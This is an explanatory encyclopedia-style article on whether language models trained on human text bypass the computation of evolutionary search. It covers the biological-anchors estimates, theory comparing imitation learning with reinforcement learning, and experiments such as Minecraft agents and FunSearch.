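# Imitating human data as a shortcut past evolutionary search

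## The computation evolution used and what language models are trained on

Imitating human data as a shortcut past evolutionary search is an idea in artificial intelligence (AI) about how language models came to do so much with far less computation than evolution used. Natural selection produced human intelligence by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead learns to predict text that people have already written. If that text records the results of human thinking, a model that learns to reproduce it may pick up many of the same abilities without repeating the search that first produced them. The idea bears on how much computation very capable AI will need, and on whether a system that starts from human examples will get stuck at about the level of the people who supplied them.

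### Search by variation and selection

Search here means finding a good solution by generating candidates, testing them and keeping the better ones. Natural selection does this without a designer. Animals of the same species differ slightly, partly because mutation and the shuffling of parents' genes give them different genes. Genetic variants that help an animal leave more offspring become more common because the offspring inherit them, and the next round of variation starts from there. Over enough generations, this process can produce an eye or a brain.

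Evolution works with very little information. An animal's success or failure does not show which of its genes helped, or what change would have helped more. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasted this with machine learning in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. A language model can get a data point from a single word, with feedback on how well it predicted that word. In evolution, a data point is an animal that lives for some years and either reproduces or doesn't, so a lot of neural activity takes place for each piece of feedback.

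Evolution can still produce very good results. Cotra's example was the eye, which is sharper and more compact than a camera and takes less energy to make. But evolution had vastly more time than camera designers, who have had about a century.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra estimated how much computation this search used in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*. The report forecasts when developers will be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, one whose widespread use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates, or "anchors", from biology.

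The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computer chips perform. The evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative model would take about as many FLOP as all animal nervous systems have performed, from the first neurons to modern humans. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which has three factors:

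- **Time.** Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the origin of animals, roughly 600 million years ago. To the nearest power of ten, that is 10^16 seconds.
- **Population.** Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment. This is the middle of the range for nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms, which number between 10^20 and 10^22.
- **Computation per animal.** Cotra assumed 10^4 FLOP per second, a guess at what one nematode's nervous system does.

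Multiplying them gives the total:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The estimate uses nematodes to represent the whole animal kingdom because there are so many of them. Together they perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion humans, at an estimated 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform slightly less, about 7 × 10^24. Humans have also been this numerous only very recently, whereas the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. Small brains therefore dominate the average over the whole period.

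All of these inputs are rough. Cotra released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* with the caveat that its quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". Retellings have added some confusion. Scott Alexander's retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, while the figure in Cotra's report is 10^41.

Cotra gave the anchor 10% of the total weight in the forecast, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation in AI. The other five anchors had median estimates between about 10^28 and 10^37 FLOP and shared 80%, and the last 10% covered the possibility that all six were much too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes the anchor as a soft upper bound. If the architectures and training methods that people design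 are at least as efficient as natural selection, people should need no more computation than evolution did. The bound is soft because that premise could be false and because the calculation leaves things out. Sempere objects, for instance, that anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their neurons.

A human brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP over the first 30 years of life, or about 10^9 seconds. (Cotra's median for this "lifetime anchor" was much higher, about 10^28, partly because the things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.) The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is 10^17 times the brain's total. In Cotra's account, the extra computation is the search that specified how a baby learns and develops. Running that design for one lifetime takes far less computation than finding it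 did. Anyone who could obtain the design, or enough of what it produces, might avoid most of the computation evolution used.

### How a language model learns from text

Nobody can write down the brain's learning algorithm. What people have in abundance is its output, and in particular text.

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of its training. The model processes an enormous quantity of mostly human-made text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text then supplies the right answer. The next-token loss measures how badly the model did: it is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For a text of N tokens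 x₁, …, x_N,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where the sum runs over every position t, and p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the model's probability for the token at that position given all the tokens before it. A token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum. With logarithms to base 2, a token to which it gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one to which it gave an eighth adds 3 bits. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, the training program calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss, and it shifts them all slightly that way. Then it repeats this on more text.

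Many tokens are easy to predict because spelling, grammar or stock phrases determine them, but others are harder. Suppose a story contains the words "Tom always forgets to carry the one, so for 47 + 38 he wrote", followed by a number. A model that had learned only that a number belongs there would spread its probability over hundreds of candidates. One that had learned addition but nothing about people would give 85 the highest probability. The likely continuation is 75, and a model needs some way of working through the sum as Tom would, including his mistake, to predict it. Raising the probability of 75 from one in a hundred to one in two cuts the loss at that position from about 6.6 bits to 1. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns, not on how it computes that probability, so a low loss on such sentences is evidence of a useful internal model of Tom but doesn't establish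 that the model reasons as a person does.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Developers turn base models into assistants with further training.

Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce the behavior shown in examples. The simplest form is behavior cloning, in which the system learns by supervised prediction of the demonstrator's next action. For a language model, the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, and each action is the next token.

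Distillation trains one system on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. Typically both are neural networks, and a small "student" learns from a large "teacher". Pretraining is rather like distillation with human writers as the teacher, although the student is trained only on the text they wrote.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions, and training adjusts it toward those that earned more reward. Unlike pretraining, RL doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a good answer, which is a great advantage where no good answer exists yet. But if the system almost never produces something worth rewarding, it has almost nothing to learn from. In this respect, RL is closer to natural selection than pretraining is. Developers of leading models pretrain them first, then apply RL.

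### The shortcut as three claims

People who say that language models took a shortcut past evolution may mean any of several things, and the evidence for one is not always evidence for the others. It helps to separate three claims:

1. Copying is cheaper than searching. Once a good solution exists, a system can learn to reproduce it from examples with much less computation than it took to find.
2. Human data carries much of what evolution and culture found. The text and other records that people leave behind contain enough of the products of both processes for a copy to be worth having.
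3. A copy can be improved beyond its source. A system that begins by imitating people can go on to do things that none of them could.

The first claim could be true and the second false. Pretraining would then be a shortcut to a fluent model with large gaps wherever people know how to do something but never wrote it down. Or the first two claims could be true and the third false. A perfect predictor of human text would put 75 where Tom put 75, and on the face of it nothing in the next-token loss pushes a model to do better than the people who wrote the text. The third claim also has a weak and a strong reading. If a system surpasses people only after extensive reinforcement learning, it is still unclear how much the human starting point contributed and whether the same system could have surpassed people without it.

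### Fourteen orders of magnitude

The largest training runs give a first indication of how much computation the shortcut might save. Epoch AI's overview of its public databases lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures from October 2026 that put the training of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, one commentator guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for what is "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model. Developers seldom publish these totals, so all three are approximate.

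If the frontier in late 2026 is 10^27 FLOP, the evolution anchor is 14 orders of magnitude larger. The gap was nearly 17 orders of magnitude in 2022, when Epoch AI's summary compared the anchor with PaLM, a Google model trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even if that pace continued, a single run would not reach 10^41 FLOP for another 20 years. But the largest runs already use about a thousand times as much computation as one human lifetime.

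The gap of 14 orders of magnitude doesn't measure how much computation human data saves. One reason is that 10^41 is closer to an upper limit than to the amount of computation needed to produce intelligence. Natural selection favored whatever left more offspring, and most of the computation in the estimate took place in worms that were not on the way to becoming anything like a human. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. If so, some of the gap, possibly most of it, comes from gradient descent being a better method than mutation and selection, and a system trained without any human writing would get that part of the saving too.

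The two computation totals also correspond to different results. Evolution produced human beings, while training produced a language model that outperforms most people at some tasks but may lack abilities that every child has. To the extent that the model lacks part of what evolution produced, its total is lower partly because the result is incomplete.

The figure of 10^27 operations covers only the training run, not the computation in the brains of the people who wrote the text or in those of their ancestors. According to the shortcut view, training can take less computation because that earlier computation happened once and its results are now available to copy. But the gap would look the same if a model trained on human text owed its abilities mainly to scale or to a good architecture. To separate these explanations, researchers need a more controlled comparison, in which they give the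 same kind of system the same task with and without human examples and measure how much search each version needs.

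## Why copying a solution takes less search than finding one

A combination lock allows a small version of that comparison, because simple arithmetic gives the cost of opening it with and without an example.

### A lock with 20 steps

Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct settings in a row, with 10 options for each, and gives no sign of progress until all 20 are right. There are 10^20 possible sequences, and someone who knows nothing about the combination has to try half of them on average. A machine testing a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

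Now suppose the learner watches the owner open the lock once. The demonstration shows all 20 correct choices. Each choice has 10 equally likely options, so it carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and the whole demonstration carries about 66 bits. The learner can then open the lock on the first attempt, without repeating any search the owner did.

In a third version, there is no demonstration, but the lock clicks after each correct setting. The learner tries the options at the first step until one clicks, then moves on to the second step. This takes at most 200 tries, and about 110 on average. Copying the owner takes 20, so a demonstration reduces the number of tries by at most a factor of 10. Nearly all of the saving over blind search comes from getting information about each step separately, which replaces a product of options (10 × 10 × 10 …) with a sum (10 + 10 + 10 …). A learner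 can get such dense feedback from imitation or from other sources, such as the clicks.

Unlike someone facing the silent lock, natural selection could keep partial solutions and build on them. For example, a patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal even before it has a lens. The evolution anchor counts the computation used by a search that already had such intermediate feedback, although the feedback was slow and noisy. The factor of 10^20 therefore can't be used to estimate how much computation human data saves compared with evolution.

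A copied solution also applies to fewer problems than a skill learned by searching. If the owner changes the combination, the copied 66 bits no longer open the lock, but someone who has learned to listen for clicks can open it almost as easily as before.

### Information per unit of feedback

A pass/fail signal carries the most information when the learner can't guess the result in advance. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected information in bits is

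H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information from a guess is greatest, at 1 bit, when the chance of success p is one half. At a 1% chance it is about 0.08 bits. The first guess at one setting of the clicking lock yields 0.47 bits. The first guess at the whole combination of the silent lock yields only about 7 × 10^−19 bits, because the learner was almost certain to fail.

Text supplies much more information than a pass/fail reward. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a token can provide at most about 16 bits, enough to pick one from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. As a model improves, it predicts more of each token from the text before it, and for most of training about 3 bits per token are left to learn. A 500-word page is roughly 650 tokens, so it offers at most about 10,000 bits to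 an untrained model and about 2,000 to a well-trained one. A pass/fail reward offers at most 1 bit, and in RL on language models it may come only after thousands or even millions of generated tokens.

The information that selection puts into a genome is harder to picture. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies in her cell. She chooses which flies reproduce over many generations and then releases the last generation. Outside, her friend Bob catches one fly, sequences its genome and decodes the message. Anything he can read there is information that Alice's selection put into the genome. (Alice could have sent the same message much faster on a sheet of paper.)

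Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple estimate of how fast natural selection can gain information. If two parents have 16 children and only two of the children reproduce, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. The essay treats 3 bits per generation as a limit for the whole species.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) later proved a much looser limit, which grows with population size. Selection can act on variants at thousands of places in the genome at once, and even weak selection at each can add up to a lot of information. In their illustration, an effective population of 10,000 gains 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, or 600 bits per generation. They think it unlikely that human ancestors achieved this, partly because strong selection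 is less efficient and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. Even at that rate, selection gains only 0.06 bits per individual per generation. A page of text offers a well-trained model about three times as much information as selection gains across the whole population in a generation.

These figures are upper limits on how much information a learner could take in, and they don't measure how useful it is. The owner of the lock might keep a diary containing millions of bits and mention the combination once. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes this objection to counting bits at all. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a reward for completing the task carries information only about that task. The post points out that RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training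 steps. It also reports that retraining a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides feedback on every token.

But the same post acknowledges that a few well-aimed bits are enough only if the model is already close to succeeding. Learning a language from nothing takes an enormous number of bits, and pass/fail rewards can't supply that many with a reasonable amount of compute. The bit counts are therefore more informative about a learner that starts from scratch, as evolution did, than about one that needs a small correction.

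### An exponential gap between imitation and reinforcement learning

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, proved that imitation can need exponentially fewer samples than RL on a problem similar to the lock. A learner starts at the top of a binary tree and goes left or right at every fork until it reaches the bottom. Only the endpoints carry a penalty, and each endpoint's penalty varies randomly between visits. A tree with K levels has S = 2^K − 1 positions.

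The proof compares the two kinds of learner by their regret, which is the total extra cost that a learner pays over N attempts compared with an optimal expert. Up to constant factors, the results are:

- **Reinforcement learning:** regret of at least √(SN), whatever the algorithm.
- **Imitation learning:** regret of at most ln S, for a suitable algorithm.

With 20 levels, S is about a million, so √S is about 1,000 and ln S is about 14. Each further level multiplies √S by about 1.4 and adds about 0.7 to ln S.

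The RL learner finds out about one endpoint per attempt. At a fork, the imitator can ask what the cost of going left and of going right would be if the expert took over from there. One answer at the top of the tree rules out half of it, and the next rules out half of what remains. If the answers are noisy, the imitator's regret grows with the number of attempts, but it still depends on S only through powers of ln S.

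Besides demonstrating the best choice, this expert gives a value for the option it would not have taken. It is also optimal, which few human demonstrators are. In this tree, a demonstration alone would be enough, since it reveals the path to the best endpoint. But the theorem was proved for a learner that can question an expert, and a learner can't question people who wrote their text years ago.

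The exponential gap also depends on the tree, where an RL learner gets no hint about which half to search. For decision problems in general, the best known guarantees give imitation a smaller advantage, a factor of about √(TAS) for T steps, A actions and S states. The theorem proves that very large savings are possible, but not how large they are in practice.

### How small mistakes compound

The owner's demonstration was easy to copy because it covered everything the learner had to do. A real imitator learns from a limited set of examples and makes some mistakes. Suppose a system trained by behavior cloning departs from the expert's choice at a fraction ε of steps, measured in situations the expert visited. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the system would make about εT of them in a task of T steps. But a mistake can take the system somewhere the expert never went. Recordings of a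 good driver contain very few examples of a car halfway onto the shoulder, so a system that drifts there may make one mistake after another.

In the worst case, a first mistake at step t spoils all of the T − t steps that remain. The chance of a mistake at each step is about ε, so the expected cost is roughly

ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published this analysis in 2010 and showed that in some very simple problems the expected number of spoiled steps is on the order of εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, compounding mistakes would spoil about 5 steps per run on average, compared with 0.1 if the mistakes were isolated.

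Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavior cloning with an added loop:

1. Train the system on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the system act, and record the situations it gets into.
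3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

DAgger gives the system an expert's examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. It outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a human as the expert, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert.

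DAgger reduces the total error from order εT² to order εT, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong action with only a small, fixed amount of added error. If one wrong setting jammed the lock for good, the learner would have nothing useful to learn about what to do next. The method also needs an expert who can answer queries during training. The people who wrote most pretraining text are not available for this, but a stronger language model can stand in for them. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents in this way.

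The quadratic cost turned out to be less general than it looked. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that developers use for next-token prediction. Added up over a demonstration, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the entire sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits the model to whole runs. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

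shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the most reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) the learner chooses among. The number of steps, T, doesn't appear. If the only reward comes at the end, as with the lock, R stays the same however long the task is. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as with DAgger.

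The proof uses the fact that the imitator and the expert are in the same situation until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The loss from a disagreement is at most R. The older analysis started from the average error per step, and converting that into a loss for the whole run added a factor of T.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beamrider*. In both, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

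They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method of querying the expert improves on this result for every class of policies. But the result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and it is independent of the task's length only if the learner reuses the same parameters at every step. Language models reuse their parameters, but no model of limited size is likely to represent all human writing exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the learner can't represent its source exactly, the trained model's error in the worst case exceeds that of the best model available by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. This holds for any training objective that adds up a loss token by token. A different statistical method avoids the growth, but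 it is impractical to compute.

Mistakes by the expert cause a separate problem. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, and a learner that has to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. The number of fixed demonstrations the learner needs for a task of T steps grows like (1 − η)^−T. With 5% noise, this factor is about 170 for 100 steps and about 10^22 for 1,000. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds grows only as a power of T. In their experiments on modular addition and school-level math problems, asking a noisy teacher about the student's own attempts worked much better than copying the teacher's answers, as the theory predicted.

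Imitation errors can be worse in robotics, where a small error in one movement can feed into the next. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that an imitator with a small error on the training data can still accumulate error that grows like 2^T. Predicting actions from earlier states instead of the current one reduces this growth, because the latest error then has less immediate influence on the robot's actions.

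Human text contains many errors and is too varied for a model to represent perfectly, so both the 2025 and 2026 results for discrete actions are relevant to pretraining. But they are worst-case theorems and don't predict how quickly a particular language model will go wrong. The more robust conclusion is that length alone doesn't make a task hard to imitate. The difficulty depends on how well the learner can represent the expert, how reliable the expert is, and whether anyone can correct the learner along the way.

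### Copying actions without their causes

An imitator can also predict the expert's actions accurately for the wrong reasons. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings, the light predicts whether the driver will be braking a moment later, so a system may learn to brake when the light is on. When the system drives, the light stays off until the system brakes, and because the light is off, the system doesn't brake.

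Pim de Haan and colleagues called this problem causal misidentification in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), and it is now usually known as causal confusion. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a causally confused system as one that has a low error on the recordings but performs poorly when it acts. More recordings of the same kind won't help, since the light and the braking occur together in all of them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common variant in which the misleading clue is the expert's previous action. People usually keep doing what they were just doing, so a system can score well by repeating the last action and then fail when it should do something different.

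The remedies supply information that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many hypotheses about which inputs influence the expert, then used targeted interventions to find the right hypothesis. They validated this only in fairly simple artificial settings. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where human demonstrators were looking, which helps the system focus on what influenced their decisions.

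Sometimes the record of an action leaves out its cause. Suppose thousands of people each open their own lock by entering 20 settings, and a model learns from lists of those settings that don't identify the locks. After the first five settings, the model can usually identify the lock and predict the other 15 with high confidence. Now the model has to open one of these locks without being told which. It picks a plausible first setting, then a second that often follows the first, and by the sixth it is confidently entering the combination of a particular lock, even though nothing indicates that this is the lock in front of it. The model is treating its own guesses as evidence about the lock, as if they had come from an owner who knew the combination.

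In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues use the term "delusions" for such errors, in which the system mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. To avoid them, the system has to treat each action as an intervention, learning from what the action leads to and not from the fact that it took it. One way to train the system to do this is to have an expert indicate what they would have done in its place, much as in DAgger. The problem doesn't arise when no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and what the system later observes, and Ortega and colleagues expect that many domains are not much affected.

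Text can have the same gap. A clerk who writes "I checked the records, and the payment arrived on March 3" has looked at the records. A language model that has learned to write such sentences can produce a date without having any records, and then rely on that date in the rest of its answer.

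## Experiments that add human data to a search

Researchers have trained systems to play the video game *Minecraft* both with and without recordings of human play. Players start without tools in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, they collect wood, turn it into planks, build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, and then an iron one, which can mine diamonds. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 per second.

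### Minecraft with human recordings

People have posted a huge number of *Minecraft* videos, but the videos don't show which keys the player pressed, and behavior cloning needs the actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) fills them in with an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from what the screen showed before and after it. For example, if a block of wood cracks and then breaks, the player was holding down the attack button. Inferring an action this way mostly requires knowing how the game responds. Predicting a player's next action also requires guessing what the player wants, and an imitator trained on the same recordings needed about a hundred times as much data.

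The team, most of them at OpenAI, paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions. They trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings, and it correctly identified 90.6% of keypresses in recordings not used in training. It then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video. The team used these labels to train an imitator that received only past and current frames. Early versions often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, compared with 35% for people, so the team removed idle frames from the training data.

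The finished imitator could chop down trees and make simple items, but much less reliably than people. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors averaged 5.44.

The team then used RL to train systems to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, with rewards for the items needed along the way. The results depended heavily on the starting point:

- A randomly initialized network earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
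- The imitator learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt iron. Its reward reached about 13.
- An imitator with extra training on videos of the early game reached a reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

A random player is very unlikely to get even the first log, because it has to attack the tree for 60 frames in a row. If it attacks in half of all frames, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is 2^−60, or about one in 10^18. This is the same problem as the silent lock, with 60 steps and two options at each. The imitator had learned from human play to keep attacking.

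The search also had to keep drawing on the human data after RL began. Baker and colleagues penalized the system for departing from the imitator's choices, and gradually relaxed the penalty. This replaced the preference for more random actions that RL algorithms often use to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, the system learned to obtain only the first four items, probably because it forgot later skills before it got far enough to be rewarded for them.

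Even with this head start, RL took 16.8 billion frames of play, using 80 GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) and more than 56,000 CPUs for six days. Training the largest imitator had taken 720 GPUs for nine days, although the RL runs started from a smaller version. The recordings made an otherwise hopeless search feasible, but learning from them also took a lot of computation.

### Minecraft without human recordings

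DreamerV3, a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, found diamonds without any recordings of human play and with a single GPU (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). As it plays, it trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and it practices on the predictions. All ten training runs found at least one diamond, but in an easier version of the game.

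| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 preset actions |
| Crafting | Dragging items around a menu | Ready-made crafting actions |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Sped up to a few steps |
| Input | Screen image | Screen image, inventory counts, health and other readings |
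| Rewards | 15 items up to a diamond pickaxe, with later items generally worth more | 12 items up to a diamond, one point each |
| Experience during RL | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Computation | 720 GPUs for 9 days (largest imitator), then 80 GPUs for 6 days (RL) | 1 GPU for 9 days |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20%, in 10 minutes | 0.4%, in up to 30 minutes |

The last figure for DreamerV3 comes from the preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

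Faster block breaking removed the obstacle that had defeated RL from scratch in the OpenAI experiment. Hafner and colleagues calculate that a player choosing at random among 25 actions would have about a 10^−560 chance of breaking a block of wood at normal speed. Their calculation assumes more options and a longer press than Baker and colleagues' does. They consider normal-speed block breaking impossible to discover without some prior knowledge of how people use computers, and they argue that holding down a button isn't what makes *Minecraft* an interesting challenge.

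DreamerV3's designers also tested PPO, a standard RL algorithm on which OpenAI's was based, in their easier version of the game. It earned about 5 of the 12 points from scratch, while OpenAI's randomly initialized network barely got started in the harder version despite having far more experience. Much of the benefit of human recordings in the first experiment therefore probably came from getting the network past an obstacle that DreamerV3's designers removed by hand. DreamerV3 itself earned about 9 points, so a better learning algorithm helped too.

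A successor, Dreamer 4, went back to the ordinary mouse and keyboard. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on about 2,500 hours of the OpenAI contractors' recordings and didn't let it play the game during training. It learned from the recordings how people play and how the game works, then used RL to search for better behavior entirely inside the resulting world model. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. RL improved on imitation alone, and by more for items later in the chain.

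### Language models inside evolutionary search

Genetic programming applies evolutionary search to computer code. Traditionally, it makes random changes to programs and keeps the programs that score well. This is slow because a random edit often breaks a program, and many improvements require several edits that are useful only together. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random edits with edits written by a language model. The model was small, with 300 million parameters, and had learned from changes programmers had made to code on GitHub.

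Their main experiment designed Sodaracers, simulated two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs. Each robot is the output of a short Python program, and one round of the search goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent program at random from those the search has kept.
2. Give the language model the parent's code and a short instruction, such as "Small change to make_walker function", and have it write an edit.
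3. Run the new program, put the resulting robot in a simulator and measure how far it travels.
4. Sort the robot by height, width and mass into one of 1,728 categories. Keep it if the category is empty or if it beats the robot already there.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this kind of search loop to natural selection, with a language model supplying the variation and a test determining fitness. Only the variation step uses a model trained on human data, so replacing that model with a random editor gives a fairly direct comparison of the search with and without human data.

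Lehman and colleagues made this comparison on a smaller task. They took a correct program that checks whether the sum of four bits is odd or even, and introduced up to five bugs. Each method had to fix all of them in one edit. Random editing's chance of success fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew. With five bugs, it failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the language model could still fix them all.

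This test suits the language model because four of the bugs were misnamed variables, which a model that has seen a lot of human code can easily recognize. The test also required a complete repair in one edit, so random editing couldn't keep partial fixes, whereas an evolutionary search could keep any that improved the score. The result is good evidence that human data helps with coordinated changes, but it doesn't measure the saving over a whole evolutionary run.

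The model was also useful in Sodarace, although its training data contained no Sodarace programs. Runs of about a million evaluations, starting from one hand-written design, filled most of the categories. The model performed much better after the team trained it further on edits that the search had accepted.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used a similar loop to make new mathematical discoveries. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to search for the largest possible cap set in a given number of dimensions. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, drawn from a grid where each coordinate can take only three values.

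For each new program, FunSearch showed the language model two earlier ones, ordered by score, and had it write the next version. The search kept several separate populations of programs. Every four hours, it deleted the worse half of these populations and restarted each with a good program from one of the others. This prevented one mediocre approach from taking over the whole search.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The results took on the order of a million samples from the model, whereas a brute-force search would have to cover about 3^1,600 possibilities. Human data accounts for only part of that difference, because mathematicians already had much better methods than brute force and the researchers supplied most of the program. Their code added points one at a time in order of priority, and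 the model wrote only the function that set the priorities.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference, as long as it was trained on enough code. They think the model used little information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. If so, the human data helped mostly by making the proposals look like sensible code.

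*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of the same name that can edit whole codebases. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025), it combines a fast Gemini model for trying many ideas with a stronger one for better suggestions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, the system matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. One of its methods multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice.

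Good proposals are especially valuable when each test takes a long time. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), testing one candidate took about five hours on a GPU. Testing a million candidates, as many as FunSearch sampled, would take about 570 years on one GPU. AlphaEvolve improved the researchers' optimization program and obtained a better bound than earlier work on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied.

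Later systems add other kinds of search or learning. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) has the language model write parts for basin-hopping, an older optimization method that repeatedly jumps away from a good solution and refines the result. With light human adjustments, it matched or beat specialized solvers on some problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that TTT-Discover also updates the language model's parameters while working on a problem, whereas AlphaEvolve leaves them fixed.

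### Changing the model, the literature and the search

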